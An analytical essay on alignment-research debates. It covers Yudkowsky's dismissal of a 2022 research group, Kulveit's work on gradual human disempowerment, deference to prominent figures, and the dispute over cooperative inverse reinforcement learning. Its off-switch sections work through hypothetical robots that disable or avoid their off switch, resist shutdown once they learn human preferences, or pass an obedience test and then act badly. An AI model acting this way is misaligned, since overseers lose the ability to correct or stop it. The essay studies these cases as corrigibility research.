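Alignment researcher Quintin Pope's critique of Yudkowsky a month later shows how a famous target can attract attention. Pope wrote a long point-by-point response to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky had argued that advanced AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Yudkowsky replied that it was "kinda long" and asked for the strongest point. Some readers were furious, and one called the reply insanely disappointing. Others thought the request was fair, since Yudkowsky had debated his views at length with Christiano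 and other critics and could not answer everyone. Pope offered his section on whether current AI improves itself. Yudkowsky said Pope had misunderstood him and that he had only meant that GPT-4 doesn't get smarter each time someone runs it. Pope added this correction to his post and explained why he still disagreed. When Yudkowsky suggested that he engage with a more careful essay instead of a podcast, Pope said he had done so seven months earlier. That post had received less than 5% as many comments as the new one got in a day.

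## "The reigning orthodoxy": a 2022 research launch and the later work on gradual disempowerment

In June 2022 Yudkowsky objected to a new group's choice of what to study. This was a less definite matter than the theorems Thornley and his critics argued about, which anyone could look up. Yudkowsky called the group's approach bad and presented this as the settled opinion of people who understood the subject. The group carried on, and in January 2025 one of its founders, Jan Kulveit, was the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing power.

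### Many boundaries instead of one

The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group announced itself on LessWrong on 4 June 2022. Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak led it from Charles University in Prague. They started from the "alignment interface", their term for a boundary between two systems with different goals. Such boundaries exist between a company and its staff, a government and the AI labs in its territory, and a developer and the AI it builds. Each raises its own problem of getting one side to act in the other's interest.

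Most researchers pick one boundary and set the others aside. Someone working on the first very powerful AI, for instance, may assume that an AI that serves its creators will then solve the political problems. The group thought it quite likely that the problems interact too strongly to be treated separately. A company might build an AI that is extremely good at understanding and persuading people. Even if the AI does exactly what the company asks, it could change how people vote, and so change the government that is supposed to regulate the company.

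The founders described three lines of research, the first on agents made of other agents. Game theory describes how agents on the same level, such as two firms or two countries, cooperate with or threaten one another. The founders knew of no equally good mathematics for the relation between a larger agent and its parts, as when a cult gains power by making its members less able to act for themselves. Voting theory describes how members' wishes combine into a group decision, but not how the group changes those wishes.

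Their second subject was people who don't agree with themselves. They modelled a person as several parts with different wants, plus some procedure, such as a vote, for combining them. A simple case shows the difficulty. Suppose three motives of equal strength rank a person's plans for the evening:

| Motive | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | Work | Exercise | Rest |
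| Health | Exercise | Rest | Work |
| Comfort | Rest | Work | Exercise |

Work beats exercise by two votes to one, exercise beats rest, and rest beats work, so an AI told to do what this person wants has no best plan. The founders also noticed that an otherwise well-aligned AI would have a reason to make the person more consistent, since consistent people are easier to serve. They thought this pressure on people could be dangerous.

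The third subject, taken from the engineer Eric Drexler's work on "comprehensive AI services", was a world with many AI systems, none strong enough to take over. In such a world, the danger may come from patterns that nobody designed but that start to behave as if they had goals.

The group already had full funding and was not asking LessWrong for money or permission. It belonged to an interdisciplinary institute at the university, and a parallel non-profit let it pay competitive salaries. It was about to hire researchers and could supervise doctoral students.

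### A reply on behalf of "the Wise"

Yudkowsky's comment began by stating "the reigning orthodoxy among the Wise", which held that the boundary between AI developers and a single AI is far harder and deadlier than every other boundary, and different in kind. An employee who sells a lab's code to China is a terrible security problem, he wrote, but preventing this takes none of the skills needed to build a very capable AI that doesn't destroy the world. He said nobody had a reasonable plan for building such an AI. He thought anyone who proposed to win over the major governments either didn't understand politics or was merely moralising.

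He also thought people were drawn to the other boundaries because the technical problem looked hopeless and these seemed easier, and that they then drew a neat diagram suggesting the two were connected. In his view, people who understood the technical problem stayed quiet because they had nothing to propose, which left the discussion to people who didn't understand it. Yudkowsky could see nothing else in the group's announcement and called it "a simply bad paradigm". He did not object to all work on AI governance, and could respect people who admitted that they were probably only helping humanity "die with more dignity", his phrase for improving odds that he considered very poor.

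Knowing which of two problems is harder doesn't settle which to work on. Suppose humanity survives only if it both solves the technical problem and handles everything else, and the chances of these are 10% and 50%. The overall chance is then 0.10 × 0.50 = 5%. Raising the second figure to 60% brings the total to 6%, while raising the first to 11% brings it to only 5.5%. But if the technical chance is just 1%, the total is 0.5%, and the same ten-point gain on everything else adds only 0.1 points, while one extra point on the technical problem adds 0.5. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on how close to hopeless he thought the technical problem was. Multiplying the two chances also assumes they are independent, an assumption the group had rejected.

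The comment did not fit the group's plans well. None of the three lines of research was mainly about policy, and the second concerned the boundary Yudkowsky cared about most, since a developer who instructs an AI is a person with conflicting wishes. One commenter made this point in the group's defence but conceded that the domains in the post's diagram might have misled readers. The same commenter thought that work on that single boundary relied on a vague idea of success.

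### Kulveit's answer

Kulveit went straight to what he saw as the source of the disagreement rather than answering the comment point by point, because he had followed enough of Yudkowsky's debates to guess where they would end up. He thought Yudkowsky pictured a sudden jump from AI too weak to help with alignment to AI strong enough to kill everyone. Kulveit expected mostly gradual change, with time to notice trouble and slow down. He thought this was also the deepest disagreement between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, and that neither side was likely to persuade the other.

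Gradual change would make the other boundaries matter more. If one AI suddenly becomes far stronger than everything else, whoever controls it can settle politics by force, and only its relation to its developers matters. If progress is gradual, the strongest AI at any moment is still weaker than the rest of the world combined, which will resist a takeover. Politics, firms and daily life will also have become strange before the most dangerous systems arrive. Somebody then has to work out how a population of people, institutions and AI systems can stay safe together.

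Two readers doubted that this was the real disagreement. One said that Kulveit had bundled together assumptions that someone could accept or reject separately, including that AI will improve slowly and that people can build models too weak to be dangerous but strong enough to help with alignment. The other had reacted to the launch much as Yudkowsky did, but did not regard gradual change as the crux. Kulveit replied with a tree of further questions, including whether existing non-human agents would move important parts of their thinking onto AI. Nine days after the launch, he also published a separate post, *Continuity Assumptions*, which has 44 points and probably grew out of this exchange.

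At the end of his answer, Kulveit said he found it odd that Yudkowsky had described the people who understood the problem as "relatively quiet", because many people followed Yudkowsky's writing passionately. He guessed that following Yudkowsky too closely was doing net harm. Yudkowsky had spent decades on the problem in his own way and saw no promising solution, so people who adopted the same way of thinking were unlikely to find one either.

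### What the other readers did

The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group's announcement has 91 points and 20 comments on LessWrong, and most commenters were interested in the research. One, who was developing a theory that a trained AI's values consist of many partly separate pieces, wrote a comment about as long as the post, arguing that conflict within a mind is normal for any sophisticated learning system, so AI systems will have it too. Another recommended mathematical work on games built from smaller games. A third pointed out that economists who study the inside of firms already had a lot of game theory about managers and employees but hadn't found simple answers.

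A commenter also argued that an AI can't know when to stop following a person whose wishes are slowly becoming self-destructive, because a general solution would require solving the halting problem. This objection has the same weakness as Landry's appeal to that problem.

Yudkowsky's reply may have put some people off, but the launch still drew interest. It prompted at least one reader, who had already been thinking along similar lines, to write *formalizing alignment*, which opens with the author's excitement at finding other people who wanted a formal theory of agents arranged in a hierarchy. That August, a survey of what everyone in technical alignment was doing, which has 413 points, linked to the group's announcement.

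The reply's effect on people who didn't comment is much harder to establish. The group was hiring, and a good candidate might have read the reply and applied elsewhere without telling anyone.

### An old comment as evidence in 2026

In 2026 Yudkowsky's reply came up again in a dispute on Twitter about whether LessWrong drives academics away. Habryka had said the site was unusually good at distinguishing "if X, then Y" from "X and Y", which let people discuss an argument without accepting its premise. Kulveit thought LessWrong's best-known members were often bad at this, and gave the reply as an example. He called its style arrogant and dismissive and said its claims had aged poorly. He added that it was easy to imagine someone giving up after getting such a response to a first post.

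Habryka criticized the tone more bluntly than Kulveit had, but saw no error of logic. He thought the group had drawn a picture of many boundaries, and Yudkowsky had pointed out how one differed from the rest. Kulveit replied that the post's X was the premise that the problems interact. A critic could have accepted this for the sake of argument and still said the group should do something else, such as building a demonstration that would convince governments, or protecting labs against a takeover from inside. In Kulveit's view, Yudkowsky had not considered what would follow if the premise were true.

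Both of them have a point. A critic may reject a premise, and Yudkowsky gave reasons to think that the skills needed at one boundary are useless at another. But those reasons don't show that the problems are separate. Building a safe dam and governing a river basin take different skills, but a mistake in either can ruin the other. Habryka said that core contributors sometimes put people down by declaring an idea obviously false or widely known to be false, a fault he considered much more real and a huge problem on LessWrong. "The reigning orthodoxy among the Wise" fits that description well, even if Yudkowsky meant it half in jest.

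Whether the claims aged poorly depends on which ones Kulveit meant. Yudkowsky was too quick to dismiss any appeal to governments. Less than a year later, in *Time* magazine, he himself called for an international halt to training the most powerful AI systems. His claim that nobody knew how to make a vastly more capable AI safe is harder to judge, because it concerns systems that nobody had built.

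The critic who had started the dispute described Yudkowsky's reply as the top comment under the post. Kulveit corrected this, saying that its score from Alignment Forum members had been just 1 before he linked to it on Twitter. He took this as a sign that a fair number of experienced users had downvoted it, though a score of 1 can also mean that few members voted. The score then rose, and Kulveit guessed that people were mostly voting out of loyalty to a side. The comment's present score is therefore weak evidence of what readers thought in 2022, and its low score before the dispute suggests that members had not simply adopted Yudkowsky's verdict.

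### From a footnote to *Gradual Disempowerment*

A footnote to the launch post already contained the central idea of the 2025 paper. In it, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group wrote that states, companies and similar bodies often have more power than any individual. The group added that if AI progress is gradual, these bodies will probably keep that power while slowly coming to run on computers instead of human brains.

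Kulveit had developed this into an argument by May 2024, when he talked to Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an episode of an AI safety research podcast. He argued that a company now does its thinking with a mixture of people and spreadsheets, and could shift more and more of it to AI while remaining the same company. Such organizations now have a practical reason to treat people decently, because they need people to function. As human brains become less useful, people lose bargaining power, and much of that decent treatment could disappear.

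He compared this to countries that live off oil or diamonds. A government that gets its income from natural resources needs its citizens less, and on average such countries are less democratic. Filan objected that Norway has a lot of oil and Australia has a lot of mines, yet both are democracies. Kulveit answered that the order of events may matter, because a country that has good institutions before it gets rich from its resources may be able to keep them. He also expected the pattern to hold only on average, so a few exceptions wouldn't refute it. On this account, a great deal could depend on how strong a country's institutions are when AI begins to replace its workers.

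In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and five co-authors extended the argument to the economy, culture and the state. Each of these serves people partly because people make choices as voters and customers, and partly because it depends on their work, attention and taxes. AI that replaces human labour reduces that dependence and eventually weakens the influence of people's choices too. The losses reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on changing the law, and a state funded by taxes on AI has less reason to listen to voters. *Gradual Disempowerment* concludes that people could lose their influence permanently even if no AI stages a coup and each step looks reasonable at the time. A version appeared among the position papers at ICML 2025, the machine-learning conference whose reviewers had taken part in the herding experiment.

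The most natural objection is that people with trustworthy AI systems could ask them for help in preventing this. That is close to the assumption the group questioned in 2022, that an AI aligned with its creators will solve the remaining problems. Asking for help would work if one well-meaning group controlled an overwhelmingly powerful AI. It is less convincing as a solution if many companies and states each have an AI that serves them faithfully, because each may see that the general trend is bad but be at too great a disadvantage if it stops. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on whether change is sudden or gradual, which Kulveit and Yudkowsky already disagreed about. The paper doesn't show that Yudkowsky was wrong, since people could face both dangers, and the one he feared would come first if AI improved fast enough.

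The paper continued work that had gone on since the launch. By January 2025, Kulveit had posted on LessWrong about periods in which humans and AI systems working together would outperform either alone (114 points) and about hierarchical agency as a missing piece of alignment (115 points). He told Filan that the group's four other members were working with him on the mathematics of agents with limited reasoning and on experiments in which language models negotiate with one another. One of them, Nora Ammann, co-authored the paper, as did David Krueger, whose earlier research programme the launch post had listed among the most closely related.

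Yudkowsky's reply was very unlikely to stop this group. Kulveit had come from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, knew Yudkowsky's arguments well and already had funding, colleagues and an academic affiliation. The group's continued work therefore doesn't show how an unaffiliated researcher would respond to such a reply, which they might have taken as the field's final answer.

### Choosing a subject because Yudkowsky had

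TsviBT is unusually open about having followed Yudkowsky's lead. In *The problem of graceful deference*, the essay that led to the argument with Wei Dai, TsviBT recalls working on decision theory in 2016. When people asked why, TsviBT talked about understanding what kinds of agent are possible and how to set an AI's values. TsviBT now wishes the answer had been "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", with interest in the subject and some knowledge of mathematics as secondary reasons.

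TsviBT goes on to make a much larger claim in the essay, that people who deferred to Yudkowsky put too much effort into technical research and too little into "social victory", meaning persuading everyone not to build dangerously capable AI. In TsviBT's view, no single person was to blame, because many people made the same mistake for the same reason. But they could have stayed more open to approaches they didn't want to pursue themselves or didn't know how to evaluate.

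They could also have said that they were deferring. TsviBT suggests some ways to do this in *Tools for deferring gracefully*. Someone who hasn't studied a question can refer a critic to the person they trust, and agree to reconsider if that person loses the argument. They can separate what they have worked out from what they have heard, as in "the experts who make sense to me say alignment is hard, but I haven't tried it myself". They can also state the opinion they held before learning what others thought. For Yudkowsky's 2022 comment, this would mean replacing "the Wise" with a list of names and asking which of them had reached the conclusion independently.

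One reader worried that people would stop offering arguments, since giving the best available case for a position helps everyone else even if it isn't what convinced the speaker. TsviBT suggested giving both, first the real cause of the belief and then the best argument for it. A former student of TsviBT's raised a more serious objection in a comment on *Tools for deferring gracefully*. The student said they recognised their deference and didn't endorse it, but deferred anyway because social pressure and grantmakers both rewarded it. Unlike people who hold the usual view, someone who openly disagrees has to defend an entire position from scratch to anyone who asks. In that case people may follow the orthodoxy without believing it, and admitting to deference would put them at a disadvantage unless others did the same.

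### Were the mistakes visible?

Dai didn't think people had needed to defer to Yudkowsky. In the comments on *The problem of graceful deference*, he listed what he saw as Yudkowsky's errors, starting with the plan to win by technology. Yudkowsky had decided to aim for a safe and very powerful AI without worrying enough that this would inspire others to build their own, and he had thought a small team could win the race while also solving the safety problem. According to Dai, he had also expected faster progress than the problems allowed, even in decision theory, which is still far from solved about sixteen years later. Dai thought Yudkowsky had encouraged excessive deference by writing so confidently, and that he still paid too little attention to dangers other than a takeover by misaligned AI. Those other dangers would include gradual disempowerment.

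Dai had argued against these judgements in posts and comments at the time, and he wanted to know why others had missed the mistakes. He suggested that because Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to the problem, readers wrongly inferred that he was also good at choosing a direction.

TsviBT replied that Yudkowsky's skill in explaining the background was strong evidence of good strategic judgement. TsviBT added that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to improve the chances of social victory, by bringing together the people who now argue for it. Another commenter was less sure that this had helped, because Yudkowsky's writing had also drawn many talented young people into building AI. TsviBT asked who could have predicted that in 2006 or 2010.

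Dai also asked what had caused TsviBT and others to defer, whether it was age, human nature or a salary from an organisation Yudkowsky had founded. TsviBT called this a good question but off-topic, then answered part of it, saying that people can only choose which questions to investigate first and that wanting to stay in step with one's group is human nature. To TsviBT, the salary had felt like a reason to defer less. TsviBT had also told dozens of newcomers between about 2016 and 2019 to stop trying so hard to defer.

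Dai's old posts are good evidence that one capable person could see the problems early. They don't show that a typical newcomer could have known that Dai was right and Yudkowsky wrong, since both had thought about the subject for years and both gave reasons. A newcomer without time to check those reasons would only have exchanged one authority for another by siding with Dai. But even that newcomer should have recognized from Dai's public disagreement that the question was open, which takes much less work than answering it.

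### What people's own accounts can establish

TsviBT's account of 2016 is fairly credible, because people rarely invent a less flattering motive for their own work. But TsviBT was recalling events from nine years earlier and mentions other causes. Someone who liked mathematics and found decision theory interesting might have chosen it without Yudkowsky's example. TsviBT also still considers the longer technical explanation true. Yudkowsky influenced TsviBT through years of essays and research, so we can't conclude from this account that a single critical comment, like the one Kulveit received, changes what people study.

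As a mentor at several training programmes, including MATS, TsviBT also saw newcomers at workshops go from one established researcher to the next asking what they should work on. TsviBT tried to make them see that they were "downloading a consensus to defer to" but never found a way. This suggests the habit is common, though a mentor who worries about deference may notice it more readily than independent thinking.

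The claim about the whole field needs more support than this. People who enjoy mathematics and programming were more likely to find LessWrong than people who enjoy politics, and they might have preferred technical work whatever Yudkowsky said. Persuading the public also looked much less promising before ordinary people had used a capable chatbot. To separate these causes from deference, someone would have to ask newcomers what they plan to work on, once before they meet the field's well-known researchers and again a year later.

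## A framework its author says was misread: Dylan Hadfield-Menell and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher now at MIT, started the 2026 Twitter dispute in which Kulveit brought up "the reigning orthodoxy". His own complaint was about the reception of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a mathematical framework he published as a graduate student at Berkeley. It describes a robot that serves a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. He says people from LessWrong spent the next decade refuting a claim he never made. Thornley and Kulveit answered their critics on the forum, but Hadfield-Menell never posted there, and most of the arguments he describes took place in offices and at conferences. The papers and some of the criticisms are public, though, so we can compare what he wrote with how critics interpreted it.

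### A goal that only one player knows

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers what someone wants by watching them act. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, saw two problems with using this to give a robot its goals. The robot might adopt the person's wishes as its own and try to get coffee for itself instead of for the person. Watching an expert is also a poor way to learn, because someone who makes coffee efficiently won't show the robot where the spare beans are or what to do about a pot left on the heat.

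They therefore defined a game in which two players, a human and a robot, act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on what the human wants. The human knows this, but the robot starts with only a set of possibilities and their probabilities, and learns more from what the human does. Because they share the reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though nobody programmed in teaching or learning as a goal.

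One of their examples involves making office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and only the human knows θ. The human goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are slightly better. Two staples are worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, while one of each is worth 1, so a human who thought only about this step would make two staples. The robot would then conclude that the human prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the first step is worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

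A robot that assumes a human always picks the action that is best in itself will misunderstand a human who is trying to teach it. The framework was built to reach conclusions like this. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors also proved that finding the best pair of strategies is much easier in the framework's games than in general games with hidden information. They warned that such pairs are "only part of the story", because nobody can program the human to follow their half of the plan.

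### The off switch in numbers

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the same four researchers applied the framework to a robot with an off switch. In the game, the robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much the action is worth to the human. It can act at once, bypassing the switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow the action or press the switch.

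Suppose the robot puts a 70% chance on the action being worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance on it being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the robot waits, a human who judges correctly will allow the action when it is good and press the switch when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. A robot with the same goal as the human will leave the switch alone, because the human pressing it is evidence that the action was a mistake.

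The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and a human who makes mistakes can reverse it:

| Robot's belief about the action | Act at once | Wait for a human who is always right | Wait for a human who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of 10, 30% chance of −20 | 1 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −20 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| Certain of 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

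In the bottom row, the robot gains nothing by waiting even for a perfect judge, and it loses by waiting for a fallible one. In the middle row, the robot is still uncertain, but it does slightly better by overriding the fallible human than by waiting. We would sometimes want this. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

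The general results follow the same pattern. If the human is perfectly rational, the robot never has a reason to disable the switch, and it has a reason to keep it whenever the action might turn out either good or bad. If the human makes mistakes, whether the robot keeps the switch depends on how uncertain it is and how bad the mistakes are. Designers can't solve this just by making the robot more uncertain, since a robot with no idea what people want would be useless.

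### "Fully updated deference"

The standard objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation. "Deference" here means the robot's willingness to let people overrule it, not readers' trust in a famous commenter. The robot defers because people know something it doesn't about what they want. Once it has learned everything it can about this, it has no further reason to obey, and a robot able to foresee this may resist being switched off in the meantime.

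The table's first row shows how this could happen. Suppose the robot could disable the switch, find out what the action is worth another way, such as by reading the human's old messages, and then act only if the action is good. That plan is worth 7, while waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time is worth 5.7, so the robot disables the switch.

If the robot correctly learns what the human wants, this is harmless, since it will only do things the human would welcome. It becomes dangerous if a flaw in how the robot learns leaves it certain of the wrong thing. Scott Alexander illustrates this in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The humans point out that it isn't sure of the colour, and that if it lets them shut it down, they will probably fill the universe with things of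 the right colour. The AI asks what the colour is, and once they say red, it no longer needs them. Alexander admits that it took him a very long time to see the point.

Alexander's essay includes a short debate between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, the senior author of both papers and founder of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Russell maintained that the AI would let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper. He also thought the objection undervalued the progress in giving a machine a method for learning human values. In his analogy, someone who can't guess the square root of a huge number makes real progress by writing down a procedure that finds it. Yudkowsky agreed that a perfect learning method would be wonderful, but replied that an imperfect one gives no protection, because the AI would extract what it needed from people and then pursue whatever it had learned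 to want.

Yudkowsky's reply seems right about an AI with a bad learning method that it doesn't doubt. Uncertainty could still be useful, though, because a less capable robot may stay uncertain for a long time, and designers could use that time to correct it. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors had already noticed the gap in the conclusion of *The Off-Switch Game*, which lists as an important limitation that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. With other sources, they wrote, the robot might "disable its off switch, learn that information, and then decide".

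### A decade of the same argument

Hadfield-Menell said in 2026 that he had always meant CIRL as a language for analysing possible solutions to alignment, not as a solution itself. It lets researchers state their assumptions precisely and compare proposals. Yet for about ten years, he said, people from LessWrong sought him out at his lab, at workshops and at conferences to convince him that it wasn't a solution. Some came to his office to give talks about it. When he told them they had misunderstood the idea, few believed him at first, though many eventually did.

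Hadfield-Menell eventually decided that his visitors hadn't reached this reading by themselves. He thought they believed Yudkowsky read the work this way, so nothing he told them could change their minds. He had explained the framework to Yudkowsky in person, and thought Yudkowsky was worried that people would take it as a claim that uncertainty solves alignment. He would have preferred readers to say that uncertainty about goals was important but not enough, and then do a lot of research on it. Instead, he said, they used his framework to argue that the work was a dead end.

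He had opened the dispute with a story about an economist who published a paper on alignment and posted about it on LessWrong while Hadfield-Menell was in graduate school. The economist argued that alignment would have a certain property if certain assumptions held. According to Hadfield-Menell, the commenters only told the economist that the assumptions were false. The economist asked him what the point of engaging was and, as far as Hadfield-Menell could tell, never worked on alignment again.

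Hadfield-Menell refused to identify the economist, so nobody else can read the post or the replies. Habryka guessed that the account left something out, because in his years as a moderator he had rarely seen an aggrieved person summarise a dispute fairly. He later added that the economist had probably deserved better feedback. Even if every detail is accurate, the story doesn't establish why the economist left, since someone who has written one paper on alignment may go back to economics for many reasons.

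Habryka counted over 100 posts and at least 500 comments about CIRL on LessWrong. He said he had read the paper more than five times and spent over 50 hours on the subject, and that several researchers had worked on it full-time for years. He wished the forum had paid it less attention. He thought the original paper was measured, but said that Russell, its far better-known author, later presented CIRL as the way AI ought to be built, and that readers had been right to respond to this. He searched the site for a comment in which Hadfield-Menell corrected the misunderstanding and found none.

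Lawrence Chan, a former student at Russell's center, agreed with parts of both accounts. Hadfield-Menell had explained the framework to him several times, starting in about 2017, and Chan regretted never writing the explanation up. He accepted that Russell had described the work differently and that Hadfield-Menell hadn't posted. But he thought the forum had discussed the idea a lot, though not very well or charitably. He guessed that the median commenter had not read the paper. He partly blamed MIRI for being uncharitable, both in person and in what its supporters wrote.

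Habryka's count can't settle this, because 500 comments could all repeat one misreading. Chan was only guessing about the median commenter, although he was in a good position to do so. Andrew Critch, another researcher, gave some independent support. He said he used to constantly fight strange misinterpretations of CIRL among fans of LessWrong and MIRI, and that this was partly why he went to work at Berkeley in 2017.

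### What the papers and their critics wrote

Neither 2016 paper claims to have solved alignment. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* offers a "formal definition" of the problem and a framework for designing algorithms and analysing incentives. Hadfield-Menell says the strongest claim in *The Off-Switch Game* is that "giving machines an appropriate level of uncertainty about their objectives leads to safer designs". This claim is about the direction of the effect, not whether it is large enough.

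Two other sentences make the misreading easier to understand. *The Off-Switch Game* also argues that formulating a problem in this way "naturally leads to corrigible incentives", where a corrigible machine is one that lets people correct it or switch it off. And the first paper ends with its authors' belief that "the best solution" is to design machines that provably converge to the right purpose. This is a hope for future research, but a hurried reader could think the paper had proposed such a machine.

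Ryan Carey's critique is the best evidence of how a serious opponent read the work. MIRI funded the research and presented it in its *New paper* announcement as a response to *The Off-Switch Game*, which counts against the idea that critics were responding only to Russell's public statements. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey asked what happens if the programmers make a mistake. In his main example, the robot's reward function has a 10% chance of containing a sign error. In half of the cases with an error, the robot takes an action that loses the human 50, whatever the human tells it. A 5% chance of losing 50 is an average loss of 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2 in the other cases, so on average they lose whatever instructions they give.

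Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. If the programmers force the robot to shut down on command, the human can expect to gain 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the situation where the switch works, it will, and the human faces the same loss again. Carey concluded that a shutdown mechanism should be a small, separate module that works even when much of the system is wrong.

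None of this misrepresents the theorems. Carey wrote that they apply if the designers make no errors, but argued that designers will make some. He ended by suggesting that researchers could describe a safer system within the CIRL framework. Hadfield-Menell had a similar use in mind for the framework, as a common language in which a critic could say exactly which assumption fails.

Hadfield-Menell was unfair to this paper in 2026. He said it merely introduced new assumptions in a long and complicated way and wouldn't pass peer review anywhere. But Carey (2018) was published at that year's AIES, a peer-reviewed conference on AI, ethics and society. He also complained that Carey's introduction implied that his own earlier paper with Smitha Milli and others ignored robots with a wrong model of human values. The introduction does give that impression, but the 2017 version of Carey's paper goes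 on to examine the earlier paper's proposed safeguard, in which the robot obeys for a trial period and keeps obeying if it predicts the human's orders badly.

Carey's counterexample is a robot that can't tell two actions apart, one good and one bad. It sees the human choose what it takes to be the same action every time, so its predictions look perfect and it passes the test, but it then does the bad one forever.

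The framework remained in use among people who took its limits for granted. Carey and Everitt (2023) returned to the subject in *Human Control* and proved that a CIRL robot does shut down appropriately under four conditions, including that the human never asks for an unneeded shutdown and that the robot knows what the human has observed. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) replaces the perfectly rational human with one who makes mistakes, and finds that a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper recommends that designers avoid learning methods that ignore uncertainty.

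### Which author to believe

Russell's public account was bolder. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he treats the off-switch problem as the core of controlling intelligent machines, and the theorem as a step towards provably beneficial AI. Habryka quoted a statement from Russell's side that a machine gains by leaving its off switch alone "if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective". This omits the condition that the human judges well. Without that condition, an uncertain robot may still bypass the switch, as the one in the middle row of the table would.

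Hadfield-Menell argued that readers should judge a paper by its contents and hold the author of a popular book responsible for what the book says. He said that reviewers in his part of computer science don't know who wrote the papers they assess. Habryka thought that nobody really reads this way, and that everything an author has said about an idea is evidence of what the idea is. On this view, if a researcher publishes an algorithm for self-driving cars and then urges companies to put it on the road, critics have to consider both the algorithm and the advice.

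Each rule suits a different question. The theorem's correctness depends only on the paper, but whether young researchers should spend years on CIRL depends partly on what its advocates expect it to achieve, and Russell was its leading advocate. A critic could easily have separated these questions by saying that the theorem holds but Russell expects too much of it. That would have spared Hadfield-Menell most of those visits, and Carey did roughly that.

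It is harder to excuse people who kept attributing Russell's view to Hadfield-Menell after he had told them it wasn't his, because his own word was better evidence than a co-author's book. His interpretation was also public, though Habryka said at one point that it "appears written down nowhere" except perhaps in the summary of one podcast. In a Future of Life Institute interview recorded at a conference in 2019, Hadfield-Menell called CIRL a definition of how a human and a robot can be rational together when the human's preferences are fixed. On Filan's podcast, AXRP, in 2021, he called it a "formalization of a class of assistance games", where "assistance games" is his general term for games in which a machine acts on a person's behalf.

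Most forum readers probably knew of Rohin Shah, whose critique of coherence arguments had done well on LessWrong. When he spoke to the Future of Life Institute, he was a doctoral student working with Russell and two of the other authors. In his series on value learning, which appeared on LessWrong in 2018 and 2019, he wrote that CIRL is "not meant to be a blueprint for a value-aligned AI system". He explained that building a practical version would not be enough, because the purpose was to clarify what people should be trying to build. Chan took Shah's warning as a sign that the misconception was already widespread, though teachers often give such warnings as a matter of course. Either way, a reader who relied on the forum alone could have found the author's interpretation there by early 2019.

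That makes deference a more plausible explanation for why the misreading lasted, but academics made the same mistake. Chan said that reviewers at machine-learning conferences often mistook papers about the framework for algorithm proposals, then complained that the algorithm was missing or unimpressive. He called the share who understood the difference embarrassingly low. Those reviewers had little reason to defer to Yudkowsky. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists CIRL among three approaches to stopping machines from resisting shutdown, and notes a debate over whether its behaviour is a feature or a bug.

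Some of the center's own work encouraged this reading. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve these games so that researchers could apply them to larger problems. Hadfield-Menell and Russell were co-authors. Chan considered this paper closer to treating CIRL as an algorithm, though researchers can solve a game without believing that it captures all of alignment.

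Critch's explanation doesn't require deference either. He said that if you tell LessWrong readers that something might help, some will reliably reply that it isn't enough. He had learned to begin posts by saying that the idea would not save the world by itself. On this account, readers turned "uncertainty makes robots safer" into "uncertainty makes robots safe" because that is how they read most proposals.

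Chan also mentioned an informal survey by another student at Russell's center, in which about two-thirds of the students agreed more with Yudkowsky than with Russell about the off switch. These students knew the mathematics and had a professional reason to side with their own center, so if most of them agreed with the forum, its verdict can't have depended only on loyalty to Yudkowsky. The survey was small and Chan gave no details, but its result fits Carey's calculations and the limitation Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors stated in 2016.

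The objection was therefore reasonable, and Russell's public statements explain why people first raised it against CIRL. Deference to prominent commenters probably did its damage later. Richard Ngo, who wrote a set of exercises for people entering alignment research, pointed to fully updated deference as the reason CIRL doesn't solve the problem. This is a fair answer to a student who thinks it does. But a newcomer who learns the answer without reading the paper also comes to believe that the paper was an attempt at a solution, and may see no need to ask its author what else it was for.

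The clearest sign that readers had missed something came from Habryka. During the dispute he talked to Filan, who pointed out an aspect of *The Off-Switch Game* that Habryka had missed and now found valuable. Habryka then wrote Hadfield-Menell a long summary, conceding that the framework's intended use had received little attention, which he thought was sad and probably involved some kind of mistake by many people. Hadfield-Menell refused to read it because it began by disputing how academics behave, a general question he had said he didn't want to debate. Habryka replied with an insult. If someone who had spent over 50 hours on the subject could miss what the author considered its main use, less diligent readers surely did too.

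### A cautious agent that few people discussed

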